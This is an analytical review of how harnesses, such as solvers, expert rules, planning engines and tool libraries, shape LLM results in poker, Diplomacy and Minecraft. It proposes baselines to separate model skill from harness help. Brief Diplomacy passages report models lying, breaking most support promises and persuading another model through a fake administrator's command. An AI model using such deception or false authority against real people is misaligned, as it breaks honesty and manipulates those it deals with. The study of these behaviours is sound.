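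The caption is more plausible. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with the plain prompt themselves and report an error of 25, close to the standard errors of 30 and 37 that Provost and colleagues found for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 over 5,000 hands. Under the appendix's definition, the standard error would be only 13, which would require several times as many hands or a much steadier style of play. Another appendix table gives PokerSkill's result as −61 ± 66 without naming the model, and this result may come from an earlier run.

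### Does the harness "unearth" hidden skill?

Li and colleagues argue that models already have a lot of poker knowledge but fail to apply it. A model can explain pot odds or bluffing when asked, but during a hand it has to choose which of many principles matters most. They call this the "decision-binding problem" and say PokerSkill is designed to "unearth" the models' latent skill. As evidence, they cite Opus 4.6, which loses 204 with a plain prompt and 80 with PokerSkill, with the same weights.

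The rules-only arm makes this much less persuasive. Opus 4.6 gains 124 mbb/hand, but replacing it with a program that picks the first option would still gain 72. That part of the improvement doesn't require latent skill, because a model could achieve it by deferring to the rules. The models also lack some of the knowledge in the rules. Li and colleagues themselves say that the preflop tables provide a "calibration signal that the model's parametric knowledge lacks", meaning that the model didn't learn the right frequencies in training.

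Much of this knowledge comes from solvers. The experts studied solver results and wrote what they learned into the tables and budgets. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "solver-free" to mean only that PokerSkill doesn't call a solver during play.

GPT-5.5's gain of 75 over the rules is better evidence for their view. The gain has to come from decisions where the model departed from the first viable action or chose a different bet size, since the two agents otherwise play identically. But the model might have made those decisions well, including the river bluff, by using its own knowledge of poker or by following the written advice, which the first-option program ignores.

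The first-option program may also understate what the rules can do. Li and colleagues say that the viable actions are unranked, so taking the first is fairly arbitrary. In the printed hand, for example, it would mean bluffing the river every time. Against an opponent who never adapts, that loses nothing if bluffing and checking are equally good, but it loses money whenever another option on the list is better. A program that picked at random from the list, or used an order tuned on separate hands, would show how much the result depends on this choice. Neither needs a language model, so testing them would only require playing the hands. If a better program lost only 80 or 90 mbb/hand, most of GPT-5.5's apparent contribution would disappear.

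Li and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of the expert system and the model's judgement are "not isolated". To test more directly whether the model already has the skill, they could ask it to classify its hand, describe the board and list reasonable actions before choosing one, without giving it any expert content. If the model only needs help organising what it knows, this should recover much of the gain. They could also give the model deliberately bad budgets to see whether it sometimes overrides them using its own judgement, or mostly follows the harness and plays badly.

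Li and colleagues describe three common patterns in the hands that lost the most. The model sometimes picks a poor bet size, which is largely its own error, although the harness suggests sizes. The code sometimes mislabels a borderline hand. The budgets also don't account for later betting rounds, so the model can use up a hand's budget on the flop and turn and then face a difficult decision on the river. A stronger model might not fix the last two problems, because it is prompted to trust the label and stay within the budget.

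### ToolPoker: asking for the answer

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and connects the model to a solver during play. The system, ToolPoker, uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. At each decision, the model writes a query describing its situation and receives the equilibrium action, along with figures such as the probability of winning and the hands each player is likely to hold. The model then explains its reasoning and states an action.

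The researchers first trained the model on 5,000 worked examples that included solver queries. They then used reinforcement learning on 400,000 game states, mainly to make the model's final action agree with the solver's. The model received a reward of +1 if the actions matched and −1 if they didn't, along with rewards for using the right format and making successful queries.

The games are simpler than the one in the GTO Wizard benchmark. Limit hold'em has fixed bet sizes. Leduc hold'em has a deck of six cards, with one private card for each player and one shared card. The table shows the chips won or lost over 100 games.

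| Opponent | Leduc: model alone | Leduc: ToolPoker | Limit: model alone | Limit: ToolPoker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFSP | −57.5 | +11.5 | −53.5 | +60.5 |
| DQN | −93 | +18 | −188 | +63 |
| DMC | −73 | +1 | −144 | +61.5 |
| Equilibrium program | −68.5 | −3 | −101 | −5 |

NFSP, DQN and DMC learned to play through reinforcement learning. The equilibrium program is CFR+ in Leduc and DeepCFR in limit hold'em. Both repeatedly adjust a strategy to reduce regret over past choices.

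ToolPoker does far better than the model alone, but Lin and colleagues don't report a harness-only baseline, in which the solver's action goes straight into the game. We can estimate that baseline for one opponent, CFR+. An equilibrium strategy breaks even on average against itself when the players swap positions, so the solver alone should score about zero. ToolPoker's −3 is slightly worse, but 100 games are too few to establish such a small difference when a single game of Leduc can move as many as 14 chips. Against the three learning programs, we don't know what the solver would have won, so the model's contribution could be positive or negative.

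The model's contribution seems unlikely to be very positive. Lin and colleagues found two types of error that explain why ToolPoker falls short of the equilibrium program. Sometimes the model describes its cards or the board incorrectly in the query, so the solver analyzes the wrong situation. At other times the solver returns the right answer, but the model does something else. A few lines of code that passed the game state to the solver and played the result would make neither error.

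Still, a small model doesn't automatically make good use of a solver. When Lin and colleagues removed the reward for matching the solver's action, ToolPoker's results in Leduc fell to −58.5 against NFSP, −72 against DMC and −54.5 against CFR+, close to those of the model without a solver. Simpler queries also seem to help. A version that called several poker tools separately averaged +0.5 chips across the four Leduc opponents, compared with +6.8 for the version that got everything from one call, though this difference may be noise. Forming a query and following the answer are real skills for an AI agent, but a benchmark score for them shouldn't be called "strategic reasoning".

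Lin and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its play, which a solver alone can't do. They had another language model grade the explanations from 0 to 2. In Leduc, the model learned to write like a poker professional without the solver, but it needed the solver to get the numbers right. A version trained to reason like a professional, but without access to the solver, scored 1.93 for using game-theoretic principles instead of rules of thumb, almost the same as ToolPoker's 1.96. For factual accuracy, it scored only 1.06, compared with 0.86 for the original model and 1.95 for ToolPoker.

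## Diplomacy: planning engines, computed routes and strategic advice

ToolPoker's solver chose the move, so its language model had little to add. A language model still has plenty to do in the board game Diplomacy when another program chooses the moves, because the players also have to talk to each other.

Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe before the First World War. Seven players each control one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, each able to maintain one army or fleet, and a player who owns 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players first negotiate in private, and no promise is binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once.

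A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong, so fights depend on support. If an Italian army in Venice attacks an Austrian fleet in Trieste, it is one against one and the attack fails. If a second army in Tyrolia supports the attack, it is two against one and the fleet has to retreat. The supporting unit can belong to another player, which is why so much of the negotiation is about support. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of options at about 26 per unit, so a player with ten units has over 100 trillion combinations to choose from. Players can exchange messages in "full-press" games but not in "no-press" or "gunboat" games.

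### Cicero: a planner with a spokesman

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's Cicero, the first AI system to play the full game at a human level. Its 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model wrote the messages, while a separate planning engine chose the moves.

The engine started from a network trained to imitate human players, which predicted everyone's orders from the board and the conversation so far. People don't always play like the average human, especially when another move would be much better for them, so the engine then adjusted these predictions. It assumed that each player i wants to maximise

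U_i(π) = u_i(π) − λ D_KL(π_i ∥ τ_i)

where π_i gives the probability of each set of orders that player i might choose, π collects these probabilities for all the players, and u_i is the expected value of the result to player i. The imitation network's prediction is τ_i, and D_KL measures how far π_i departs from it. A large λ keeps the prediction close to human habits. In each round of the calculation, the engine computed

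π_i(a) ∝ τ_i(a) exp(Q_i(a)/λ)

where Q_i(a) is the value of orders a given the current predictions for the other players, and averaged the result with earlier rounds.

Suppose the imitation network assigns a probability of 0.8 to England retreating and 0.2 to England attacking, and that retreating is worth 0.1 to England and attacking is worth 0.3. With λ = 1, the formula gives a 23% chance of an attack, slightly above the network's 20%. With λ = 0.1, it gives 65%.

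After predicting the other players' orders, the engine chose the best orders for Cicero in response. It then gave the dialogue model an "intent": the orders Cicero planned for itself and those it sought from the recipient. If the intent had Cicero moving to Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the dialogue model might ask for that support. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or revealed too much. Bakhtin and colleagues write that the intents relieved the dialogue model of most of the need to learn which moves were legal and useful.

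They also measured how much the intents improved the messages by having Diplomacy experts rate unfiltered messages in 126 situations. When the dialogue model was given neither the board nor an intent, 62% of its messages were consistent with the state of the game and 21% were of notably high quality. Adding the board raised these figures to 84% and 29%, and then adding the intent raised them to 87% and 37%.

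Messages also influenced Cicero's moves, because the imitation network took the conversation as input. In one example, Cicero was playing France and proposed to end a fight with England. When England agreed, the engine estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat, and moved its own fleet away. When England sent a hostile reply instead, the engine estimated about a 90% chance of an attack, and attacked first. The dialogue model that wrote Cicero's messages still deserves little credit for its moves.

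Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiations. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with an equal share of 14.3% for each of the seven players. Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, which follows from Cicero's score because the other six players in each game split the remaining points. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

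### How much did the talking help?

The league results can't separate Cicero's planning from its diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate them with 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The messages were ordinary English in 60 games, only statements about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games in the last 60.

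The type of message made little difference. Statements about moves, the best type, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with two to four humans each, and Cicero won 20. This overstates Cicero's advantage because copies of Cicero filled all the remaining seats, 99 of 168 in total. If all players had been equally skilled, Cicero would have won about 14 games, and the chance of it winning 20 or more would have been around 1%. Comparing results for the same power gives clearer evidence of Cicero's strength. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 final centres and humans 1.0, although as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

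Cicero was much less persuasive than the humans. The players recorded their planned orders before negotiating, so Wongkamjan and colleagues could count how often a player adopted a suggested move they hadn't already planned. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 10.9%. The researchers conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and hasn't mastered communication.

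The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the experiment probably understates the value of talking to humans. It compared the message types only in games between copies of Cicero, which persuaded each other just 7.0% of the time. A human might refuse to ally with a player who never answers, or who answers with nonsense. Testing this would require a harness-only baseline for the full game, in which Cicero's planner plays against humans but sends no messages.

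Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, labelled messages with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. In human games, all eight correlated with gaining centres in the same year, with coefficients from 0.13 to 0.24. These correlations don't show that the messages caused the gains, because players with good prospects may have more to discuss and more people who want to talk to them.

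A planner can play well without messages. Diplodocus, Cicero's no-press relative, used openings that experienced players avoid. For example, it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly at sea. A professional player interviewed for *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits Diplodocus with raising the level of skill possible in gunboat Diplomacy.

DipLLM is a language model trained on a planner's evaluations. Xu, Chai and colleagues had an older program play games, used a search similar to Cicero's to value the possible orders, and trained the model to favour the valuable ones. During play, the model picks an order for one unit at a time. It beat Cicero in no-press games with an estimated 1.5% as much training data, although the researchers switched off search for every agent in the main comparison. DipLLM chooses its moves without a planner during play, but they aren't evidence that an ordinary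 language model can plan, because a planner produced DipLLM's training signal.

### The Good Start Labs harness

In August 2025, the company Good Start Labs and collaborators released a harness without the planner or the special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes the harness, which is intended to let any off-the-shelf language model, including ones with 24 billion parameters, finish a full-press game. The model negotiates, keeps a private diary, rates its relationship with each power from "enemy" to "ally", and writes the orders.

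Making this work took a lot of effort on the description of the board. In Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, the builders describe a "coaching setup" that took a long time to optimise, and give their aim as providing all the information the model needs and nothing more. For each region with a unit in it, the harness prints a block of text. The published example is an Italian army in Venice:

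| What the harness prints | Kind of help |
| --- | --- |
| Italy owns Venice and has an army there | Raw observation |
| Tyrolia is an empty neighbour, and Trieste is a neighbour with an Austrian fleet | Raw observation, if the map counts as part of the rules |
| The nearest foreign units are the fleet in Trieste and an army in Vienna, with the route to each | Derived fact |
| The nearest centres that Italy doesn't control are Trieste and Tyrolia, with the route to each | Derived fact |

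The routes depend on the type of unit, since armies can't enter the sea and fleets can't go inland. The prompt also lists legal moves for every unit. The list leaves out support for other players' units, but the model can write orders that aren't on it, so the list isn't an action filter. If an order is invalid, the harness prompts the model again, and if the new order is also invalid, the unit holds.

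Finding a route on this map is easier than solving most mazes. The interesting destinations are usually one to three moves away, and the difficulty is that another player may be trying to enter the same region. Even with a computed route, the model still has to judge whether Austria will defend Trieste, whether Germany would help to attack it, and whether Venice would be safe once the army had left. But the choice of what to print is a hint about strategy, because a list of nearby centres that the player doesn't own looks a lot like a list of targets.

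Some of the printed facts are also wrong. The example lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, which it isn't on the standard board. Tyrolia also borders Vienna, so the army could reach Vienna in two moves, but the printed route goes through Bohemia and takes three. The example may be only a rough illustration, and the version that Duffy and colleagues published at a conference in 2026 leaves out the route to Vienna, though it still lists Tyrolia as a centre. A second example shows a Russian fleet in Sevastopol in what looks like the opening position, but its list of nearest centres omits Rumania, which is next door and unowned at the start of the game. If the harness makes such mistakes during play, a model that relies on it will miss good moves that it might have found from the map.

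### Telling the models to attack

In early tests, the models mostly kept their units where they were. Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, gave hold orders 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly forceful sets of prompts to make the models move more.

| Prompts | What they added | Mistral-Small's hold orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Priorities for orders, with support for the player's own attacks first | 45.8% |
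| Version 2 | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", a demand to name centres to capture, more examples of support | 24.1% |

The prompts also affected results. Devstral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, won three out of ten games as France with the baseline prompts and nine out of ten with version 3. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the win rate is 7% to 65% with the baseline prompts and 55% to nearly 100% with version 3.

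This is almost purely strategic advice. Whether to attack or defend is one of the main choices in Diplomacy, and version 3 largely settled it before the game began. Devstral-Small still had to find attacks that worked, and it deserves credit for those. But readers of a benchmark that reported only the 90% win rate would probably also credit the model with the decision to play aggressively.

The advice may also work only against certain opponents. When the other powers hold half their units in place, a player who keeps advancing will find many undefended centres. A good human player would exploit an opponent who left Venice empty whenever there was a chance to take Trieste. Because version 3 added examples and a planning requirement along with the exhortations, we can't tell from the experiment which of these produced the extra wins. A version with the examples but no exhortations would help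 to separate their effects.

### Replaying one turn

Full games use many tokens and their results vary a lot, so Duffy and colleagues also developed a method that uses fewer. They save a position and replay a single phase from it between 30 and 120 times with one change to the prompt. This takes about an eightieth as many tokens as playing the same number of full games. They used the method with Devstral-Small controlling every power and found three prompt changes that increased the share of successful orders.

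The first was to repeat the list of legal moves in a short summary. This added no information and hardly any computation, because the moves were already elsewhere in the prompt. Devstral-Small apparently had trouble finding or using them in a long prompt.

The second was an explanation of support orders with twelve worked examples. It raised the overall success rate for orders, but most of the improvement was in ordinary moves, and support orders improved little. The examples may have made the model more careful about its orders in general, or changed which moves it tried, rather than teaching it how support works.

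The third change removed the history of earlier orders. Devstral-Small did better by this measure without it, although a human player would want the history because it shows who has kept their promises and who is moving towards whom. Duffy and colleagues had noticed that models tend to be influenced by orders from previous rounds.

The share of successful orders doesn't show whether any of the three changes would have led to more wins. An order counts as successful if it takes effect, and a cautious move into an empty region nearly always does. A failed attack can still be useful if it keeps an enemy unit busy, a point made in the version 2 prompts.

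### Does strategic reasoning emerge without training?

Duffy and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning "emerges as a natural consequence of large-scale language modeling" and doesn't require special training. Their best evidence is a ranking in which each model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small in 20 games, which ended by the in-game year 1925 at the latest. For the ranking, they went back to the plainer baseline prompts to avoid biasing how the models played.

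The plainer prompts still included strategic advice to "Expand aggressively" and "Avoid passive hold moves", along with a remark that holds are usually wasted. The paper describes the baseline prompts as the product of months of optimisation. The harness also seems to have printed the same computed routes for every model.

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
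| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The score is the number of years the player survived, plus its supply centres at the end and a bonus for winning early. Surviving to 1925 adds 25 points. France starts with three centres, so a player who kept just those until 1925 would score 28. Gemma's average is only 1.4 points above that, while o3's is 13.2 above.

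The gap between o3 and Gemma is far too large to be luck. The ± figures appear to be 95% intervals, because they fit the p-value of 0.79 that Duffy and colleagues report for the difference between o3 and Kimi-K2. If so, o3's lead over Gemma is about seven standard errors. Gemma and o3 had the same kind of help, so the gap must come from the models or from how well each could use the help.

We can therefore conclude that some general-purpose models play Diplomacy much better than others without being trained for it. The stronger models also ordered units to hold less often, used support more successfully and coped better with large armies. For example, o3 gave hardly any more invalid orders as it gained units. These results don't show how well o3 would have played without the harness's help.

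Duffy and colleagues also suggest that strategic reasoning may "saturate" at a fairly small scale, because the models' scores differ less than they do on traditional language benchmarks. There are two simpler explanations. First, the 25 points for survival make up most of each score. Without them, o3 has 16.2 points and Gemma has 4.4, so o3 scores nearly four times as high. Second, the harness handles some of the tasks that weak models find hardest, such as listing legal moves and measuring distances, which probably narrows the gap.

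Models' scores correlate only moderately (0.65) with their general ability, as measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. With just 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

The evidence on diplomacy is weaker than that on conquest. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in no-press games (p = 0.021) but by only 0.65 points in full-press games. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. But the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points, so chance could easily explain the difference between the two leads.

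They also used language models to judge whether players kept their promises, and found that players broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of them. They interpret this as strategic, because models usually kept promises to stay neutral but broke about two thirds to three quarters of their promises of support. However, support is also the order that models most often get wrong. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a player that meant to help but wrote an invalid order would be counted as breaking its promise.

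In a separate persuasion test, Turkey began with all six other powers as enemies and had one round of negotiation to win them over. Mistral-Small played the six, and the prompt specified which persuasion method Turkey should use. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command succeeded in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lies. An attempt succeeded if Mistral-Small changed the "enemy" label in its notes, which is easier than getting it to move an army. The test measures how easily Mistral-Small is persuaded more than whether a model would think of these methods by itself.

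Two case studies of Kimi-K2 are similarly ambiguous. As a powerful France, it threatened Italy, got every concession it asked for and invaded anyway. As Turkey, it gave up Constantinople to an o3-controlled Russia and later thanked Russia by sharing intelligence about the other players. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that Kimi-K2 assesses its opponents' strength. It might also have been responding to its own position on the board, which was much better as France.

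### What a run without the routes would show

The most useful missing experiment is a run without the computed routes. Duffy and colleagues varied the advice, the examples, the history and the layout of the legal moves, but report no games in which a model had to work out the distances itself.

Such a run should keep the list of which regions border each other, because without it the test would partly measure whether a model remembers the map. The six opponents' prompts should also stay the same, since removing their routes too could make France's task easier. The only change would be to remove the nearest enemies and centres, and the routes to them, from France's prompt.

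If o3's score stayed near 41 and Mistral-Small's dropped, the routes were mainly helping the weaker model, and the original results understated the gap between the two. If both dropped a lot, the scores depended heavily on the harness's navigation. The scores could also rise, since the printed routes may contain mistakes and Devstral-Small wrote better orders with less history in its prompt.

The ranking cost $250 for o3 and $15 for Mistral-Small, so repeating it without the routes would be affordable. Twenty games per condition would be enough to detect a change of four or five points in o3's score, but not a smaller one. Gemma would be a poor choice for the test. It scores only slightly above a France that never expands, so its score could hardly fall unless it started losing its home centres.

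A harness-only baseline would take even less compute. A short program could move each unit one step along the printed route to the nearest centre that France doesn't own, and send no messages. It might do surprisingly well against passive opponents. If it scored 35, the models that scored below 35 would have done worse than a program that only follows the harness's list of targets, and o3's contribution would look closer to six points than thirteen.

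Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, provide some evidence on which parts of the game are hard for newer models. They gave models a board from a human game as text and asked for the next board. When the prompt included every player's orders, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol got the entire board right in 40.5% of cases. A program that assumed every order would succeed got 51.1%, but only because of the simple phases in which players retreat, add or remove units. In the movement phases, where orders conflict, GPT-6-Sol scored 10.1%, compared with 4.8% for the program. GPT-6-Sol usually got most of the board right, even when it missed a unit or two.

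When the prompt included only one player's orders, GPT-6-Sol had to guess what the other six players would do, and its success rate fell to 7.5%. Training on past games helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, reach 65.1% with everyone's orders, but only 20.8% with one player's.

The same difficulty affects the choice of moves. Ni and colleagues had an agent propose up to ten sets of orders, use a trained model to predict the result of each, and play the most promising. When the model was given the other players' orders, this worked almost as well as using the game's real rules engine. Without them, the agent gained almost nothing, because it kept choosing plans whose predicted results were better than their actual ones.

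These results suggest that computed routes help only modestly in Diplomacy, at least for strong models. A forecast of the other players' orders, such as "Austria will probably leave Trieste", would help far more than a route to Trieste, and a harness that provided it would take over much more of the game. Cicero's planning engine supplied such forecasts.

### Newer harnesses

Other recent work changes what the model receives. The agent in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the state of the game, send messages and move its units, so it has to decide what to look up. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) moves the game to ancient China, with seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on a map of 46 territories. Knowledge of the standard European openings helps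 little there, which would make it a good setting for a test without computed routes. But each copy also gets a persona based on historical and philosophical texts, and a persona can act as strategic advice.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, replace human advice with advice that an AI system writes for itself. Three of these researchers also worked on the Good Start Labs harness. One agent, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, plays the game. A second agent divides the records of play into segments and stores recurring patterns as "skills". The Diplomacy skill "explore", for example, is advice to start the game by scouting the borders and working out the neighbours' intentions before committing to a plan, and to stop exploring if someone attacks the home centres. The first agent retrieves these skills during later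 games, and training improves both agents together.

Wu and colleagues describe the system as competitive with leading models in multi-player games. Its skills are strategic advice given during play, like the exhortations to attack, but the system derived them from its own experience. It would be reasonable to credit the whole system with discovering them. Crediting the 8-billion-parameter player is harder, and would require testing it with an empty skill bank and a different model with a full one.

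## Minecraft: program libraries that play the low-level game

The Diplomacy harness computed routes but left the model to order each move. In Minecraft, many harnesses find the route, move the character along it and dig at the end. Minecraft is a video game set in a world of cubic blocks, which players dig up, carry and build with. The game generates each new world at random. It sets no goal, so researchers often use getting a diamond as a test.

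### What a diamond demands of a player

A new player starts with nothing and breaks trees for logs, which become planks and sticks for a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace smelts into iron for an iron pickaxe, the first pickaxe that can mine diamond.

Besides knowing this order, the player has to recognise blocks on the screen, move around without falling or burning, and find ore. Diamonds are hard to find because they are rare and deep, and the player sees only the exposed faces of blocks. Most of the search therefore involves exploring caves or digging tunnels blind.

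*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) timed proficient players on the early steps, counting each twentieth of a second as one action. The median player took 50 seconds (about 970 actions) to make a crafting table and 2.3 minutes (about 2,790 actions) to make stone tools. Fewer than half made a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes. Even breaking one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

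### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play by writing programs. This version of GPT-4 couldn't see images, so it couldn't have played from the screen. Its programs ran on Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. Mineflayer reports the character's position, health, inventory and surroundings as data, and its plugins find paths and collect blocks. Wang and colleagues added functions such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `smeltItem` and `killMob`.

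Voyager has three main components, all of which call language models:

- The curriculum chooses the next task. GPT-4 reads a description of the character's state and lists of past successes and failures, then proposes something new but not too hard. GPT-3.5 adds background by asking and answering questions about the game.
- Self-verification checks the result. After GPT-4 writes a program and the harness runs it, a separate GPT-4 call reads the inventory, judges whether the task is complete and suggests a fix if it isn't. GPT-4 gets up to four attempts, with error messages and feedback from the game.
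- The skill library stores each program that passes. For later tasks, the harness retrieves the five most relevant programs and puts them in the prompt.

Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the best alternative that Wang and colleagues tested. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs.

### One request for iron

Suppose the curriculum proposes "Mine 3 iron ore". GPT-4 could complete the task with a program much like this one, which is simplified:

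```
equip(stone_pickaxe)
exploreUntil(direction = down, stop = iron ore nearby)
mineBlock("iron_ore", 3)
```

| Step | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| Decide that iron should come next | GPT-4, from the state that the harness prints |
| Know that iron needs a stone pickaxe | GPT-4 |
| Know to look downwards | The prompt's authors, who use iron ore as a worked example |
| Explore until ore is near | A function written by Wang and colleagues |
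| Locate the ore | Mineflayer |
| Plan a path, walk there, dig, and pick up the ore | Mineflayer's plugins |
| Combine the steps and repair mistakes | GPT-4, with example programs in the prompt |
| Confirm success | GPT-4, with an example explaining that iron ore turns into "raw iron" |

GPT-4 did a substantial part of this by choosing a sensible task, identifying the right tool and writing working code. But it didn't have to interpret images, steer or aim, and for iron it didn't have to work out where to look.

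Locating the ore is the most questionable step. `mineBlock` asks Mineflayer for blocks named "iron_ore" within 32 blocks of the character. Mineflayer searches the part of the world that the server has already sent to the player's computer. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed from Mineflayer's code that the search doesn't check whether anything is in the way, so it can return ore buried in solid rock, which is privileged information. The Voyager prompt includes an instruction to always set the search distance to 32, followed by "Do not cheat", but this limits only how far away the buried ore can be.

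The harness also limited the harm from mistakes. When the character died, it came back with its inventory intact, whereas a human player normally drops everything. The harness also picked up the crafting table and furnace after each program.

### What the ablations removed

An ablation removes or replaces one component of a system to measure how much that component matters. Wang and colleagues tested six components this way. The table shows how the number of different items changed in four of these tests.

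| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Random tasks instead of the curriculum | 93% fewer items |
| No self-verification | 73% fewer items |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code instead of GPT-4 | About 82% fewer items (GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many) |
| No skill library | Progress levels off later in the run |

The drop in performance with GPT-3.5 is good evidence that the model mattered. GPT-4 still ran the curriculum and the verification in that test, so the drop came only from changing the model that wrote the code.

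The curriculum result is harder to interpret. The random version picked tasks from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, often before the character had the tools for them. The 93% drop in items found shows that a bad order does severe harm, but not that GPT-4's order was better than an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues also tried a manual curriculum, and Voyager found fewer items with it than with GPT-4's. But the manual curriculum's ten tasks led to a single diamond, so it had little chance of producing as many different items.

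Wang and colleagues never removed Mineflayer or their own functions, because GPT-4 would have had no way to play without them. The library wasn't enough by itself, since ReAct and Reflexion, two simpler agent designs adapted to the same environment, found only two to five kinds of item per run. But the ablations don't show how much of Voyager's score depended on the library, because every version tested had it.

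A harness-only baseline would have been easy to run. The ten tasks of the manual curriculum translate almost directly into calls to `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `smeltItem`, so a short script could make those calls in order and retry any that failed. If the script reached a diamond in one run out of three, Voyager's diamond would be evidence only that GPT-4 could work out the order and write the script.

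### Taking away the view through rock

Yi and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to removing part of the library. They built their own tools, similar to Mineflayer's, and tested each model in two conditions. In one, the tools had data on every block in the loaded part of the world, as Mineflayer does, and in the other, only on blocks that the character had recently seen or touched. The model, prompt, tools and worlds were otherwise the same. Each model played an hour of game time in ten worlds, five times per condition.

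| Model | Got as far as a diamond, line of sight only | Got as far as a diamond, all loaded blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 72% | At least 98% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 40% | 94% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 32% | 90% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 32% | 76% |

All three Flash models did better with the view through rock than Kimi, the strongest model, did without it. Someone comparing published scores from two harnesses could easily conclude that a weaker model was better at Minecraft.

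The two conditions also differ in the tools' range and how long they retain information, but neither difference explains the gap. When Yi and colleagues let the restricted tools detect what was behind obstacles and changed nothing else, DeepSeek's diamond rate rose from 32% to 86%. The unrestricted tools kept 98% of their advantage in overall score when limited to 32 blocks, Voyager's range, so Voyager's rule against cheating would have made little difference.

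More time didn't make up for the missing information either. Without the view through rock, DeepSeek's rate reached only 46% after two hours of game time, about half its rate after one hour with that view.

To find out where the help mattered, Yi and colleagues split the game into stages and gave DeepSeek the equipment for each. In stages that didn't require finding a hidden target, such as making a furnace, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with line of sight and 149 with all loaded blocks. In stages that required finding something, it succeeded in 41 with line of sight and 125 with all loaded blocks. When given a stone pickaxe and ten minutes to make an iron one, it succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with line of sight and all 30 with all loaded blocks. Iron is common enough that DeepSeek usually found it in a full run anyway, so the library probably helps with the iron request above mainly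 by saving time.

A harness can restrict what the model reads and still have this problem. In another test, the model's prompt and its own queries included only what the character had seen, but the tools still used all loaded blocks when carrying out an action. When DeepSeek requested a tunnel towards diamond ore, the tool usually returned coordinates before breaking any blocks. An auditor who read only the prompts would have missed most of this help. DeepSeek got a diamond in 80% of runs and GLM in 88%.

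Thirty human volunteers also tried the diamond stage with the same tools and line of sight only. They made a diamond pickaxe in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 for DeepSeek. The volunteers saw the known blocks as a 3D picture, while DeepSeek mostly read them as text, so the comparison doesn't isolate search skill. The volunteers' successes do show that the search is feasible and doesn't require an hour, since each attempt lasted at most 15 minutes of game time.

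In the restricted condition, the character can still see in every direction at once, even in the dark, and recognise every block perfectly. Narrowing its view to roughly what the screen shows cut DeepSeek's diamond rate to 10%. The harness also includes written advice on the depth at which ores occur and how to dig for diamonds. Even Kimi's 72% therefore reflects this help and automatic pathfinding, as well as Kimi's own decisions.

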